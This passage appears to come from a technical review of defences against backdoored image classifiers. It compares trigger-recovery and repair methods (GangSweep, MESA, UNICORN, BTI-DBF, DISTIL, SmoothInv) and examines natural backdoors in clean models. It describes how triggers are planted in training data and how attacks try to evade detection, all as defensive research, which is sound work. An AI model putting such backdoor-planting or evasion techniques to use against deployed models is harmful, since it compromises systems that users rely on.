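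They then compute two statistics from the logits, the raw class scores a model produces before converting them to probabilities. The shift distance is the highest logit after adding the mask minus the highest logit before. If a stop sign's top score is 12 and the mask produces a score of 25 for "speed limit", the shift distance is 13. An ordinary perturbation tends to change the logits only enough to change the answer, so the new top score might be 9 and the distance −3. The shift variance measures how much the changes in the logits vary. A planted trigger should have a low variance because it changes the logits in much the same way for every image. For each class, Zhu and colleagues score how unusually large the distance is and how unusually small the variance is, using medians as Neural Cleanse does. They flag the class if the average of the two scores is above 2.

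| Model | Triggers planted | True target class | Flagged by persistence | Flagged by distance | Flagged by variance | Flagged by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 7 | none | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | 0, 1, 2 and 4 | 4 | none | 4 |

The average was right every time, although the variance alone never was. The correct results seem to come mostly from the shift distance, with the variance helping to rule out the false alarm on ImageNet. Persistence isn't enough, because three clean classes in the CIFAR-10 row had masks that worked on more than 90% of other images.

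GangSweep's best results are on models with several planted triggers. Zhu and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model in which a white square could appear in either bottom corner. GangSweep's mask showed both squares, whereas Neural Cleanse returned a single patch somewhere else. In another test, they flipped some training images horizontally so that the trigger moved from one side to the other. Retraining with GangSweep's masks cut the attack success rate to 0.6%, but retraining with Neural Cleanse's mask left it at 74.9%. They explain, plausibly, that once a direct search has found one pattern that makes the model misclassify nearly every image, the classification loss is close to zero and no longer pushes the search towards another.

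In this comparison, Neural Cleanse had only one mask for repairing the model. Neural Cleanse found that repeating the search can remove several triggers, so a fairer comparison would have allowed repeated searches. GangSweep is also an odd example of a generator covering a range of patterns, because its detection test relies on the generator returning nearly the same mask every time. One mask can show two triggers, but GangSweep has no loss term that encourages the generator to explore the patterns around them.

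### How MESA covers the range

Qiao and colleagues made coverage the explicit goal of MESA, the max-entropy staircase approximator. They could not use an ordinary GAN, because its discriminator learns by comparing the generator's output with real examples. Here, those examples would be a large sample of triggers that work on this particular model, but the defender has none and even the attacker has only one. Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct examples, have the same problem.

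The defender can, however, test any proposed trigger. Let $F(x)$ be the average probability that the suspect model gives to the target class when the defender pastes trigger $x$ onto randomly chosen clean images. Qiao and colleagues use this probability in place of the ASR because it changes smoothly and so has a gradient. Testing triggers at random would be hopeless, because a 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 values with 256 levels each, which makes about $10^{65}$ possible patches.

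MESA divides the problem using success thresholds $\beta_1 < \beta_2 < \dots < \beta_N$. For each threshold there is a set of triggers that beat it,

$$\mathcal{X}_i = \{x : F(x) > \beta_i\},$$

and each set contains the next, since a trigger that beats 0.9 also beats 0.8. Qiao and colleagues train one small network $G_i$ per threshold to spread its output as evenly as possible over $\mathcal{X}_i$. That is an easier task than learning how $F$ rises and falls everywhere, because each network only has to distinguish triggers above its threshold from those below it.

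Stacking the sets approximates $F$ with a staircase. With ten thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, a trigger with $F(x) = 0.85$ belongs to the eight sets with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8. If each set adds 0.1 to the staircase, its height at this trigger is 0.8, which is within one step of the true value. Each network's output needs a weight proportional to the volume of its set, because an even distribution over a larger set has a lower density at every point. Qiao and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero as the number of steps grows, provided that each network covers its set evenly.

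In their experiments, Qiao and colleagues use only three thresholds, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and either take one network by itself or mix the three equally. This is enough because a repair needs good coverage of the working triggers, not exact probabilities. They assume that a trigger with a higher ASR has a higher probability, and they acknowledge that the exact relation is arbitrary. The distribution does not describe which triggers attackers tend to choose.

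Each network minimises

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \beta_i - F(G_i(z))\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\hat{I}_T\big(G_i(z);\, z'\big).$$

The first part is a hinge loss. With a threshold of 0.8, a trigger that scores 0.7 has a loss of 0.1, while triggers that score 0.85 and 0.99 both have zero loss, so the network can produce either. Direct optimisation with the usual logarithmic loss would always favour the trigger that scores 0.99, because its loss is lower.

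The second part rewards variety. The natural measure of variety is entropy, which is high when the outputs are widely spread and low when they bunch together, but nobody has a simple formula for the entropy of a neural network's output in 27 dimensions. Qiao and colleagues get round this by noting that the trigger depends on nothing except the noise. The entropy of the triggers then equals the mutual information between trigger and noise, meaning how much the trigger reveals about the noise that produced it. (Strictly, the equality holds for quantities with a finite number of possible values, so for continuous triggers it is a working approximation.)

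A second network $T$ estimates the mutual information. It receives a trigger and a noise vector and outputs a number, and it learns to give high numbers to matched pairs and low numbers to pairs in which the noise $z'$ is an unrelated draw. The estimate is

$$\hat{I}_T = \mathbb{E}\big[T(G_i(z), z)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(G_i(z), z')}\big].$$

The estimate rises when different noise gives clearly different triggers, because $T$ can then distinguish matched pairs from unrelated ones. If the generator returned the same trigger every time, the two kinds of pair would be indistinguishable and the estimate could not rise above zero.

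The weight $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts relative to attack success. Qiao and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.8, trained networks with weights of 0, 0.1 and 10, and plotted 2,000 triggers from each in two dimensions. At a weight of 0, the triggers clustered at a handful of points, while at 10 they spread far beyond the set of working triggers and their average ASR was low. At 0.1, most triggers stayed above the threshold and were much more widely spread than at 0. Qiao and colleagues report that any weight from 0.1 to 1 works. DeepInspect's loss has no term for variety, so its generator could easily produce triggers that cluster as they did at a weight of 0.

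As the threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the triggers covered a visibly larger area, and the area at each threshold mostly contained the area at the next higher one, as the theory requires.

### The test on 51 triggers

A black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels has $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns. Qiao and colleagues treated patterns as equivalent if a rotation, a flip or a colour swap turned one into another, which left 51. They planted each of the 51 in its own CIFAR-10 classifier, always with the same target class and at random positions in 1% of the training images. The triggers' average attack success rate was 98.7%.

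The target class was easy to identify because MESA's triggers had an average attack success rate above 94.3% for the true target and below 5.8% for every other class.

To repair each model, they retrained it for ten passes through the clean data, pasting generated triggers onto about 1% of the images and keeping the correct labels. As a baseline, they searched directly over the raw pixels of the patch, ten times per model from random starting values, and repaired the model separately with each result. They also repaired each model with the attacker's real trigger, which gives a rough limit on what any trigger-recovery method could achieve.

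With the threshold at 0.9, the attacker's trigger had a mean ASR of 3.4% after MESA's repair, compared with 2.4% after the repair with the real trigger. MESA's worst result was 5.9%. The baseline did about as well as MESA on the easier triggers, but its results varied widely on the harder ones. In its worst run, the attacker's trigger still worked more than 51% of the time. The baseline had more chances to fail, with 510 runs in total, so the two worst cases aren't strictly comparable. Still, Qiao and colleagues found large differences between runs on the same model, and a defender who runs the search once can't tell whether it was a good run.

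The direct search had 27 unknowns, one for each colour value in the patch. MESA's generator takes 64 random numbers, passes them through a layer of 512 units and outputs 27 values. That requires $64 \times 512 + 512 \times 27 = 46{,}592$ weights, and roughly 47,000 parameters in total. The network that estimates the mutual information adds about 309,000 more during training, and the defender needs a new pair of networks for each threshold. As with the mask-free search, the extra unknowns did not make the result worse.

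### A better search, or just more triggers?

The experiment doesn't establish that a generator removes backdoors better than direct optimisation does, because MESA's repairs used many triggers, while each baseline repair used one.

A repair doesn't need many triggers. When Qiao and colleagues mixed their three networks, they drew only ten triggers in total, and the attacker's ASR still fell below 9.1% for all 51 patterns. They already had ten patterns per model from the direct search, but they used them one at a time. Retraining each model on all ten together would have shown whether the benefit came from the generator or from using more triggers. Ten direct searches also need only about as many passes through the data as one generator, since each search took 5 passes and each generator took 50.

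Repeated direct searches might produce usefully different triggers. In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) trained ten traffic-sign models with random triggers of 2 by 2 pixels and ran a direct search on each from 50 starting points. The searches returned a variety of patches, all equally effective, though only some resembled the original trigger. Harikumar and colleagues conclude that the working triggers form several separate groups, including many that the attacker never intended. This strongly supports the claim that a backdoor responds to a range of patterns, and the evidence comes from direct optimisation without a generator.

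A defender can also design direct searches to look for different triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes TopoTrigger, which searches in several rounds and adds a penalty that steers each round towards a trigger with a different shape and colour. Removing that penalty made detection worse.

A generator might still do better. Repeated searches with a logarithmic loss all move towards the strongest nearby patterns. Many recovered triggers are stronger than the attacker's, so these searches may pass through the region containing the attacker's trigger without stopping there. MESA's hinge avoids this by accepting any pattern above the threshold. Once trained, a generator can also produce new triggers with very little computation. But a defender could use the same hinge in a direct search, and ten triggers were enough here. The 51-trigger test is therefore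 good evidence for repairing a model with many triggers, but only weak evidence for using a generator to find them.

Both methods also relied on information that a real defender may not have, namely that the trigger was an opaque patch of 3 by 3 pixels and that the attacker pasted it at random positions. Because of this, the direct search had only 27 unknowns and, unlike Neural Cleanse, needed no mask. A defender who also knew that the trigger was black and white could skip both methods and try all 512 patterns.

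NeurIPS reviewers raised several of these doubts in their published reviews of *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019). One objected that black-and-white patches look nothing like the rest of an image and that some target classes are probably easier to attack than others. Qiao and colleagues' supplementary tests address these objections fairly well. They used ten triggers with random colours on CIFAR-10 and ten on the 100-class CIFAR-100, where they also varied the target class. The mean ASR after repair was about 2%.

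Another reviewer worried that the method would work only while the set of possible triggers stays small. The tests with random colours don't resolve this concern because they still used patches of 3 by 3 pixels. When Sun and colleagues ran MESA on ImageNet models with triggers of 30 by 30 pixels, the triggers it generated succeeded 36% to 65% of the time, less often than the attacker's in every model. For larger triggers, Qiao and colleagues suggest using a convolutional generator with an extra output for each pixel's transparency, so the defender would need to know only the trigger's maximum size. The extra output would be a mask like the one in Neural Cleanse, but a network would produce its values.

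## The case for learned transformations and pretrained image models

Some researchers take a middle position, solving an optimisation problem for each suspect model but letting a neural network determine which changes the search can consider. They argue that a mask and pattern can express too little, since no patch can imitate a warp. They also argue that a free choice of pixels allows too much, since many patterns that fool a model have nothing to do with a backdoor. UNICORN and BTI-DBF widen the range of changes by training new networks for every suspect model. DISTIL narrows it by using an image generator already trained on millions of ordinary pictures.

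### UNICORN: a patch in another representation

Wang and colleagues apply the mask $m$ and pattern $p$ in another representation of the image, so the image with the trigger is

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot p\big),$$

where $\phi$ converts the image and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image as it is, this is the stamping rule of Neural Cleanse.

A two-pixel grey image shows why the definition covers filters. Suppose $\phi$ replaces the two brightness values with their average and their difference, and the trigger sets the average to 0.6.

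- An image with values 0.2 and 0.4 has an average of 0.3. With the trigger, its values become 0.5 and 0.7.
- An image with values 0.6 and 0.2 has an average of 0.4. With the trigger, its values become 0.8 and 0.4.

The trigger replaces a single number, yet it changes every pixel, by 0.3 in one image and 0.2 in the other. No fixed mask and pattern over the pixels could do this, because blending two values with the same pattern can only bring them closer together. The trigger moves the second pixel's values in the two images further apart, from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.4.

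A warp needs a more complicated representation, roughly one that separates the position of things from their appearance. The defender doesn't know which representation the attacker's trigger calls for, so UNICORN learns one. It uses two U-Nets, networks that shrink an image to a coarse summary and rebuild it at full size. One network, $P$, stands in for $\phi$, and the other, $Q$, for its inverse. For each class, the defender solves for the weights of both networks together with the mask and pattern. The objective is the usual classification loss, with four limits on the solution:

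- Converting a clean image and converting it back must change it by less than 0.01.
- The mask can cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The images with and without the trigger must look alike, with a structural similarity score above 0.85, where 1 means identical.
- The trigger must control the model's answer whatever else is in the image, which Wang and colleagues call disentanglement.

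Each limit adds a penalty to the loss while the solution breaks it, and normally adds nothing once the solution satisfies it.

To measure disentanglement, Wang and colleagues split the suspect model after its last convolutional layer. The early part $h$ turns an image into internal activations, and the late part $g$ turns activations into an answer. A further mask $m'$, which the search also learns, selects about 10% of the activations. The loss is

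$$L_{\text{dis}} = L\Big(g\big(m'\odot h(\tilde{x}) + (1-m')\odot h(x')\big),\,t\Big) + \|m'\|,$$

where $x'$ is a different clean image. Suppose $\tilde{x}$ is a stop sign with the trigger and $x'$ is an ordinary warning sign. The model receives a tenth of its activations from the stop sign and the rest from the warning sign, and it must still answer "speed limit". Real backdoors seem to work this way. In a model with a planted patch, Wang and colleagues kept the activations most sensitive to the trigger and replaced the others with those of 100 random clean images. The model still chose the target class 95.3% of the time.

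Removing this constraint lowered the recovered triggers' average success on unseen images from 94.3% to 64.6% across eight attacks on one CIFAR-10 architecture. The constraint probably helps, even though constraints normally make a loss harder to minimise, because the search has only ten clean images per class. Without the constraint, the search would likely settle on changes that work on those images and few others.

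The constraint isn't enough by itself, though. When Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse, the recovered trigger's success rate on a backdoor that responds to an Instagram filter rose only from 63.6% to 70.4%. UNICORN reached 96.5% on the same kind of model, so the learned transformation probably accounts for most of the improvement on filters.

The recovered triggers are less faithful to the real ones than their success rates suggest. Wang and colleagues compared the suspect model's internal responses to the real and recovered triggers, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for a warp and 0.72 for the filter, even though the recovered filter trigger worked on 92% of images. The score also depends heavily on the limit set on the mask. For the filter, the score was 0.38 with a limit of 1% and 0.59 with a limit of 20%. The default limit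 of 10% suits these attacks, but choosing it involves a guess about the trigger.

The trained networks may also not work as the formula suggests. $Q$ has to undo $P$ only on clean images. Once the mask inserts the pattern, $Q$ receives an input unlike any clean one, and it could learn to produce whatever trigger lowers the loss. The mask and pattern would then do little more than activate this behaviour, and $Q$ would generate the trigger itself. The similarity limit keeps the trigger faint, but it doesn't ensure that $P$ has found a meaningful representation.

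### BTI-DBF: setting the normal features aside

UNICORN has to search for the backdoor's effect on the activations, which the defender knows nothing about in advance. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BTI-DBF, which starts instead with the features the model needs for its normal work. The defender can identify these from correctly labelled images, and BTI-DBF treats the remaining features as the likely location of a backdoor.

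The method splits the suspect model into $h$ and $g$ at the same point as UNICORN and learns a mask $m$ over the activations, with values between 0 and 1:

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[L\big(g(h(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - L\big(g(h(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct class. The objective is low when the features inside the mask are enough to classify an image correctly and the features outside it lead to a wrong answer.

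The defender then freezes the mask and trains a generator $G_w$, another U-Net, which takes a clean image and returns an altered one:

$$\min_w \sum_x \Big[\big\|\big(h(x)-h(G_w(x))\big)\odot m\big\| - \big\|\big(h(x)-h(G_w(x))\big)\odot(1-m)\big\|\Big].$$

Suppose a model has three normal features and one leftover feature. If the generator changes the normal features by 0.1, 0 and 0.1 and the leftover one by 2, the value is about 0.14 − 2 = −1.86. If it changes all three normal features by 1 and the leftover one by 2, the value is about 1.73 − 2 = −0.27. Training lowers this value, so it favours the first alteration, which barely changes the normal features. A limit on the distance between the original and altered images, 0.3 by default, keeps the alteration small. When the distance exceeds the limit, training reduces only the distance.

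The target class appears in neither formula, so the defender doesn't have to run a separate search for every class. After training, the defender feeds the altered images to the suspect model and takes its most common prediction as the target class. Xu and colleagues did this 50 times for each of six attacks on CIFAR-10. They also tried a version without the feature mask, in which the generator changes all the features as much as it can.

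| Attack | Trigger | Correct target with the feature mask | Correct target without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 100% | 68% |
| Blended | Faint noise over the image | 100% | 42% |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 100% | 24% |
| IAD | Different pattern for each image | 100% | 22% |
| Label-consistent | Patch on images that keep their correct label | 100% | 58% |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 98% | 44% |

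The mask matters, most of all for triggers that vary between images, and so does the choice of layer. When Xu and colleagues used features from earlier layers, the method found IAD's target in 8% to 32% of trials, compared with 100% for the last convolutional layer. They suggest that a model needs more layers to memorise complicated triggers.

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that the first formula doesn't limit the mask's size. If every mask value rises to 1, the model classifies clean images well, but the generator has no features left to change. They report that BTI-DBF can miss BadNets backdoors, which stand out less in the model's features, and that a penalty on the mask's size fixes this.

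This reasoning is plausible but incomplete. With no leftover features, a ten-class model can do little better than guess, which gives a loss of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. If the leftover features make the model confident in a wrong class, the loss is higher and the objective is lower, so the objective does favour leaving some features out. Whether this is enough to affect the search probably depends on how active the backdoor's features are in clean images, and those of a small patch may barely be active. The penalty takes almost no effort to add, so a defender might as well use it.

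BTI-DBF's generator is also useful for repair. Xu and colleagues retrain the suspect model on the altered images, then learn a new mask and update the generator for the repaired model, and repeat this for five rounds. Repeating the process helps because each new round can find triggers that survived the last one. Without repetition, the attacker's trigger still worked on 21.5% of images for BadNets and 42.3% for BppAttack, compared with 1.4% and 5.0% after the full procedure.

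The defender can also leave the suspect model unchanged and train a second network to undo the generator's changes. This network cleans every incoming image before it reaches the model. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the BadNets trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 1.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.8% to 90.3%.

An attacker who knows about BTI-DBF could try to make normal and leftover features harder to separate. Xu and colleagues built such an attack by training a backdoored model until its leftover features could also classify clean images. Their repair still reduced the attack's success rate to 0.8%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one attack that the defenders designed themselves.

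### DISTIL: steering a pretrained image generator

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, are more concerned that an overly flexible search can end in an adversarial perturbation, a computed change that fools clean models as well as backdoored ones. They therefore search through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to make pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. DISTIL uses GLIDE, a model from OpenAI trained on about 64 million images, and runs it for 50 steps without changing its weights.

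The defender chooses a source class $c$, such as "stop", and a suspected target class $t$, such as "speed limit". Let $x_s$ be the noisy image with $s$ steps to go. The suspect model influences each step by shifting the average of the distribution from which the next image comes:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \mu(x_s,s) + \Sigma(x_s,s)\,\nabla_{x_s}\log\frac{f_t(x_s)}{f_c(x_s)} + \lambda_1\eta_s, \qquad x_{s-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\tilde{\mu},\,\Sigma(x_s,s)\big).$$

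One step, followed for a single pixel with invented numbers, goes like this:

1. The diffusion model reads $x_s$ and estimates what a slightly less noisy picture would look like. For this pixel, it gives an average $\mu$ of 0.42 and a variance $\Sigma$ of 0.04.
2. The suspect model reads the same noisy image, and the defender computes how the logarithm would change if the pixel became brighter. If the slope is 1.5, the shift is 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.06.
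3. The defender draws a random number $\eta_s$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the noise strength $\lambda_1$. Suppose the result is 0.03.
4. The new average is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.51. The pixel's next value comes from a normal distribution with that average and a variance of 0.04.

A classifier computes its probabilities by exponentiating each class's raw score and dividing by the sum over all classes. That sum cancels in the ratio, so the logarithm of the ratio equals the target's raw score minus the source's. The gradient therefore pushes the picture towards "speed limit" and away from "stop". Multiplying by the variance makes the push stronger while the picture is still vague and weaker once its details have settled.

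At every step, the diffusion model makes the picture more like its training images, and the suspect model's gradients move it towards the target class. Those gradients may be least reliable at the start, when the picture is mostly noise. Developers who steer diffusion models with a classifier usually train it on noisy images, but a suspect road-sign model was probably trained only on clear ones.

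The added noise is meant to disrupt solutions that depend on exact pixel values, as adversarial perturbations often do. A planted trigger should keep working when those values shift slightly. Mirzaei and colleagues describe adding the noise to the suspect model's input, but their formula adds it to the average, so it reaches the suspect model as part of the next image. In the pseudocode in the supplement to *DISTIL*, the noise also shrinks as the steps progress.

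After the last step, the picture $\delta$ becomes a candidate trigger if the suspect model assigns it a probability of at least 0.95 for the target class. If not, the defender starts again from fresh noise, up to five times. This threshold is a weak test because the model's input is the picture alone. If the target class were a speed-limit sign, an ordinary picture of that sign would pass with any accurate road-sign classifier.

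The real test is whether the candidate transfers to other images. The defender adds it to held-out images $x'$ from the source class and computes

$$S(c,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f_t(x'+\delta) - f_c(x'+\delta)\big].$$

If stop signs with the candidate added receive an average probability of 0.90 for "speed limit" and 0.04 for "stop", the score is 0.86. If a clean model gives 0.15 and 0.70, the score is −0.55. DISTIL repeats the process for every pair of classes and takes the highest score as the score for the whole model. It labels the model backdoored if that score passes a cutoff, and names the target class from the winning pair. (A faster version tries only one source class for each target.)

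Mirzaei and colleagues call the method data-free, but although the search needs no data, the score needs clean images from the source class. A defender who has such images can also use them during the search, by overlaying the developing picture on them before passing them to the suspect model. The gradient then steers the search towards pictures that change how the model classifies real stop signs, which is much closer to what the score measures.

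The approach extends to object detectors, which name each object and draw a box around it. Mirzaei and colleagues add a gradient that moves the boxes towards a randomly chosen corner, and they include the boxes' displacement in the score.

DISTIL's triggers are also useful for repair. In a comparison on ten CIFAR-10 attacks, the attacker's trigger still worked on an average of 8.6% of images after retraining with DISTIL's triggers, 10.5% with BTI-DBF's and 25.5% with Neural Cleanse's. Mirzaei and colleagues left out each method's other components, such as BTI-DBF's repeated rounds, so this is a fair test of the triggers but not of the complete repair methods.

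### How much the diffusion model contributes

Mirzaei and colleagues removed or replaced DISTIL's parts one at a time and tested each version on six rounds of image classifiers from TrojAI. The averages below cover all six. Round 11 is the hardest, with up to 130 classes and with triggers that may work only in a certain place or colour.

| Version | Clean images in the search | Average score | Round 11 |
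|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Default with clean images | Yes | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Pixel search, no diffusion model | Yes | 65.9 | 57.4 |
| No added noise | No | 78.6 | 76.9 |
| Fixed settings instead of tuned ones | No | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | No | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Diffusion model trained on LSUN | No | 76.5 | 77.0 |

(The main paper calls these scores accuracy, while the supplement gives the default version's scores as ROC-AUC, so the differences between versions are safer to interpret than the values themselves.)

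The pixel search had clean images, so it should be compared with the version of DISTIL that also had them. DISTIL leads by almost 18 points on average and by more than 26 on Round 11. This is the best evidence in the paper for a pretrained prior, because the two methods differ only in the space of candidates they search, not in their objective.

The pixel-search result is weaker evidence against direct optimisation in general, because the search uses DISTIL's objective, which doesn't penalise trigger size. The case for direct optimisation depends heavily on such penalties. K-Arm, a direct scanner that includes them, scored higher than DISTIL on three of the six rounds.

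The added noise contributes about 3 points, more than chance would explain, since the default version's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 1.3 points over ten runs. Tuning contributes about 5.6 points. Mirzaei and colleagues chose the noise strength and the acceptance threshold using TrojAI's training models, which are labelled as clean or backdoored. Someone who has downloaded a single suspicious classifier has no such collection, so the 75.9 obtained with fixed settings is probably more realistic for them.

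Replacing GLIDE with an ImageNet model lowers the average by about 2 points, and replacing it with a model trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, lowers it by about 5. Mirzaei and colleagues consider these changes modest, but the larger drop exceeds the effect of removing the noise, so the choice of pretrained model deserves some care.

### Training a network for each model or borrowing one

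| Method | What the defender solves for | What stays frozen | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | A mask and pattern, two conversion networks and a mask over activations, for every class | The suspect model | 10 per class |
| BTI-DBF | A mask over features, then one generator | The suspect model and, in the second stage, the feature mask | 5% of the training set, though 1% also worked |
| DISTIL | One picture for every pair of classes | The suspect model and the diffusion model | None to generate candidates, some to score them |

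UNICORN falls between learned generators and direct optimisation. BTI-DBF is closer to a pure generator method such as GangSweep, but its objective concerns features instead of a target class. DISTIL uses a very large generator but is closer to direct optimisation, because the defender trains no network and solves only for an image.

Training a generator and using a pretrained one differ mainly in how the generator comes to link pixels together (the factor $J$ in the earlier update rule). A generator trained for one suspect model develops these links during the search, and nothing in them favours natural-looking triggers, so UNICORN and BTI-DBF need explicit limits on the size of a change. A pretrained model has already learned its links from ordinary pictures. They require no training by the defender and are the same for every suspect model. The disadvantage is that the attacker's trigger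 may not resemble anything in those pictures.

A defender can also combine the two by training a pretrained generator further on the suspect model. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tried this alongside a frozen generator. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, triggered by patches of 64 by 64 pixels, images redrawn in a particular style, or everyday objects such as a fork. Adjusting only the frozen generator's internal activations yielded one patch at a time, while the further-trained generator could quickly produce many different patches. They also ran TABOR, the direct method with extra penalties, after retuning it for these larger triggers.

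They then showed each method's images to 100 people, who tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Both generator methods were among the best on average, and TABOR was among the worst. People chose correctly no more than 50% of the time with any method, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The survey measures whether a person can recognise the trigger, not whether a method can detect backdoored models.

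Another of the best methods, however, used a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position and has no pretraining on images. Such a network tends to produce smooth, coherent shapes, so part of the benefit that researchers credit to pretrained image models may come from smoothness, which a defender can get with less effort.

Defenders can also use a pretrained model after the search. *Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion* (FEUD), an entry described in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), starts with direct optimisation. Its penalties discourage abrupt changes between pixels and resemblance to the target class, so that the search for a "speed limit" trigger doesn't simply return a speed-limit sign. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then describes the result, and a diffusion model redraws the trigger from that description. The redrawn trigger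 is easier to interpret, but because this last stage is designed for clarity, the defender should check that the new image still activates the backdoor.

Redrawing also can't recover a trigger that the search missed. FEUD was built mainly for patches, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* records that it struggled with other triggers, especially styles. Every method that Casper and colleagues tested also failed on styles, including the two that used a pretrained generator.

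## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary adversarial perturbation

Finding a pattern that sends almost every image to one class does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because a search can find such patterns in models that nobody has tampered with. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded an ordinary ImageNet classifier and searched it for a trigger. They found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. For comparison, they show a patch that an attacker had planted in another ImageNet model, which covers about 48 by 48 pixels, nearly five times the area. A defender who treated a smaller trigger as stronger evidence of a backdoor would therefore have suspected the ordinary model over the one that had been attacked.

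Averaging the objective over many images excludes most perturbations that fool a model on only one image. Universal perturbations, which work on many images, are much harder to exclude because a planted trigger is also a universal perturbation. A planted trigger differs from the others in that someone trained the model to respond to it, but a defender can't read that history directly from the weights. The defender has to rely on properties that planted triggers tend to have and computed noise tends to lack, such as a recognisable shape or a tolerance of small changes.

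### Trigger-like patterns in clean models

Tao and colleagues scanned 56 normally trained models, including 40 image classifiers and 14 text models, for natural backdoors. They found at least one in each model and 315 in total. They counted a pattern as a natural backdoor only if it changed the input no more than a planted trigger of the same type would.

Across 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the search found patches that worked on 88% of images on average, faint blended patterns that worked on 86%, photo filters that worked on 68% and slight warps that worked on only 32%. The search could recover planted warps, so the low figure for warps probably isn't a failure of the search. If it isn't, a warp that works on nearly every image is better evidence of tampering than a patch that does.

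The total of 315 is generous, though, because it includes composite triggers, which replace half of the picture with part of an image from another class. Those triggers worked 99.95% of the time, but a model that changes its answer when half the picture changes is not really defective.

Existing scanners found fewer patterns in clean models, all of them patches. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and the mask-free search found 65. The mask-free search optimises better than Neural Cleanse but found more than twice as many patterns, so better optimisation won't reduce false alarms by itself.

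A natural backdoor doesn't always cause a false alarm, because Neural Cleanse compares classes with one another. A clean model can pass if all its classes have equally small triggers, but the method may flag it if one class happens to be much easier to reach than the rest. Even a modest rate of false alarms matters when few models are backdoored. If a defender screens 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, and the method catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the clean models, there will be about 50 false alarms. Only about 15% of the flagged models will have a backdoor.

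Natural backdoors seem to come mostly from the training data. Tao and colleagues computed patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models all learned the same misleading low-level features. Text models have similar weaknesses. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's answer on 90% of test reviews.

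A defender can test a recovered pattern on another model trained on the same data. A natural pattern will often work there too, while a planted trigger should work only on the backdoored model. But the test requires a clean model for the same task, and a defender who has one may not need the suspect model at all.

Whether someone planted the pattern clearly matters to a person deciding whether to trust a supplier. It matters less to someone deploying a road-sign classifier, because an attacker can exploit a pattern whether or not it was planted. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on patches generated during training, which cut the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by two percentage points. A false alarm can therefore still lead to a worthwhile repair.

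### What each method uses to exclude noise

Direct methods mostly rely on penalties. Neural Cleanse penalises a large mask, TABOR also penalises scattered pixels, and TopoTrigger favours connected shapes. These penalties exclude many noise-like perturbations, but they can't exclude a compact natural patch like the 22-by-22-pixel one. They also penalise planted triggers that are large or spread out.

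MESA's entropy term rewards variety among any patterns that produce the target label, so it doesn't exclude adversarial perturbations. MESA avoids them mainly because its experiments allowed only 3 by 3 patches, which leave little room for them. On a larger patch, the same term could spread the generator's output over adversarial patterns as readily as over variants of the trigger.

A pretrained prior favours candidates that look like ordinary pictures. That should exclude most static, but not natural features such as the antlers that cause a clean classifier to predict "deer". To exclude those features, a method can penalise resemblance to the target class, as FEUD does for images. Class subspace orthogonalisation, the technique behind *CSO-LLM*, has a similar purpose for text.

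### SmoothInv

Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, use noise to screen out adversarial perturbations, as DISTIL does, but they build it into the model they search. Their method, SmoothInv, replaces the suspect model's probability for class $t$ with an average over noisy copies of the input:

$$\bar f_t(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_t(x+\delta_i),\qquad \delta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

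It then solves directly for a change $d$ to a single clean image $x$:

$$\min_{d}\;-\log \bar f_t(x+d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

The search uses no mask or penalty. It starts from $d=0$ and makes 40 noisy copies of the image. It averages the model's outputs, moves $d$ a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and scales $d$ back if its length exceeds $\varepsilon$. After 400 such steps, the loss has usually stopped falling.

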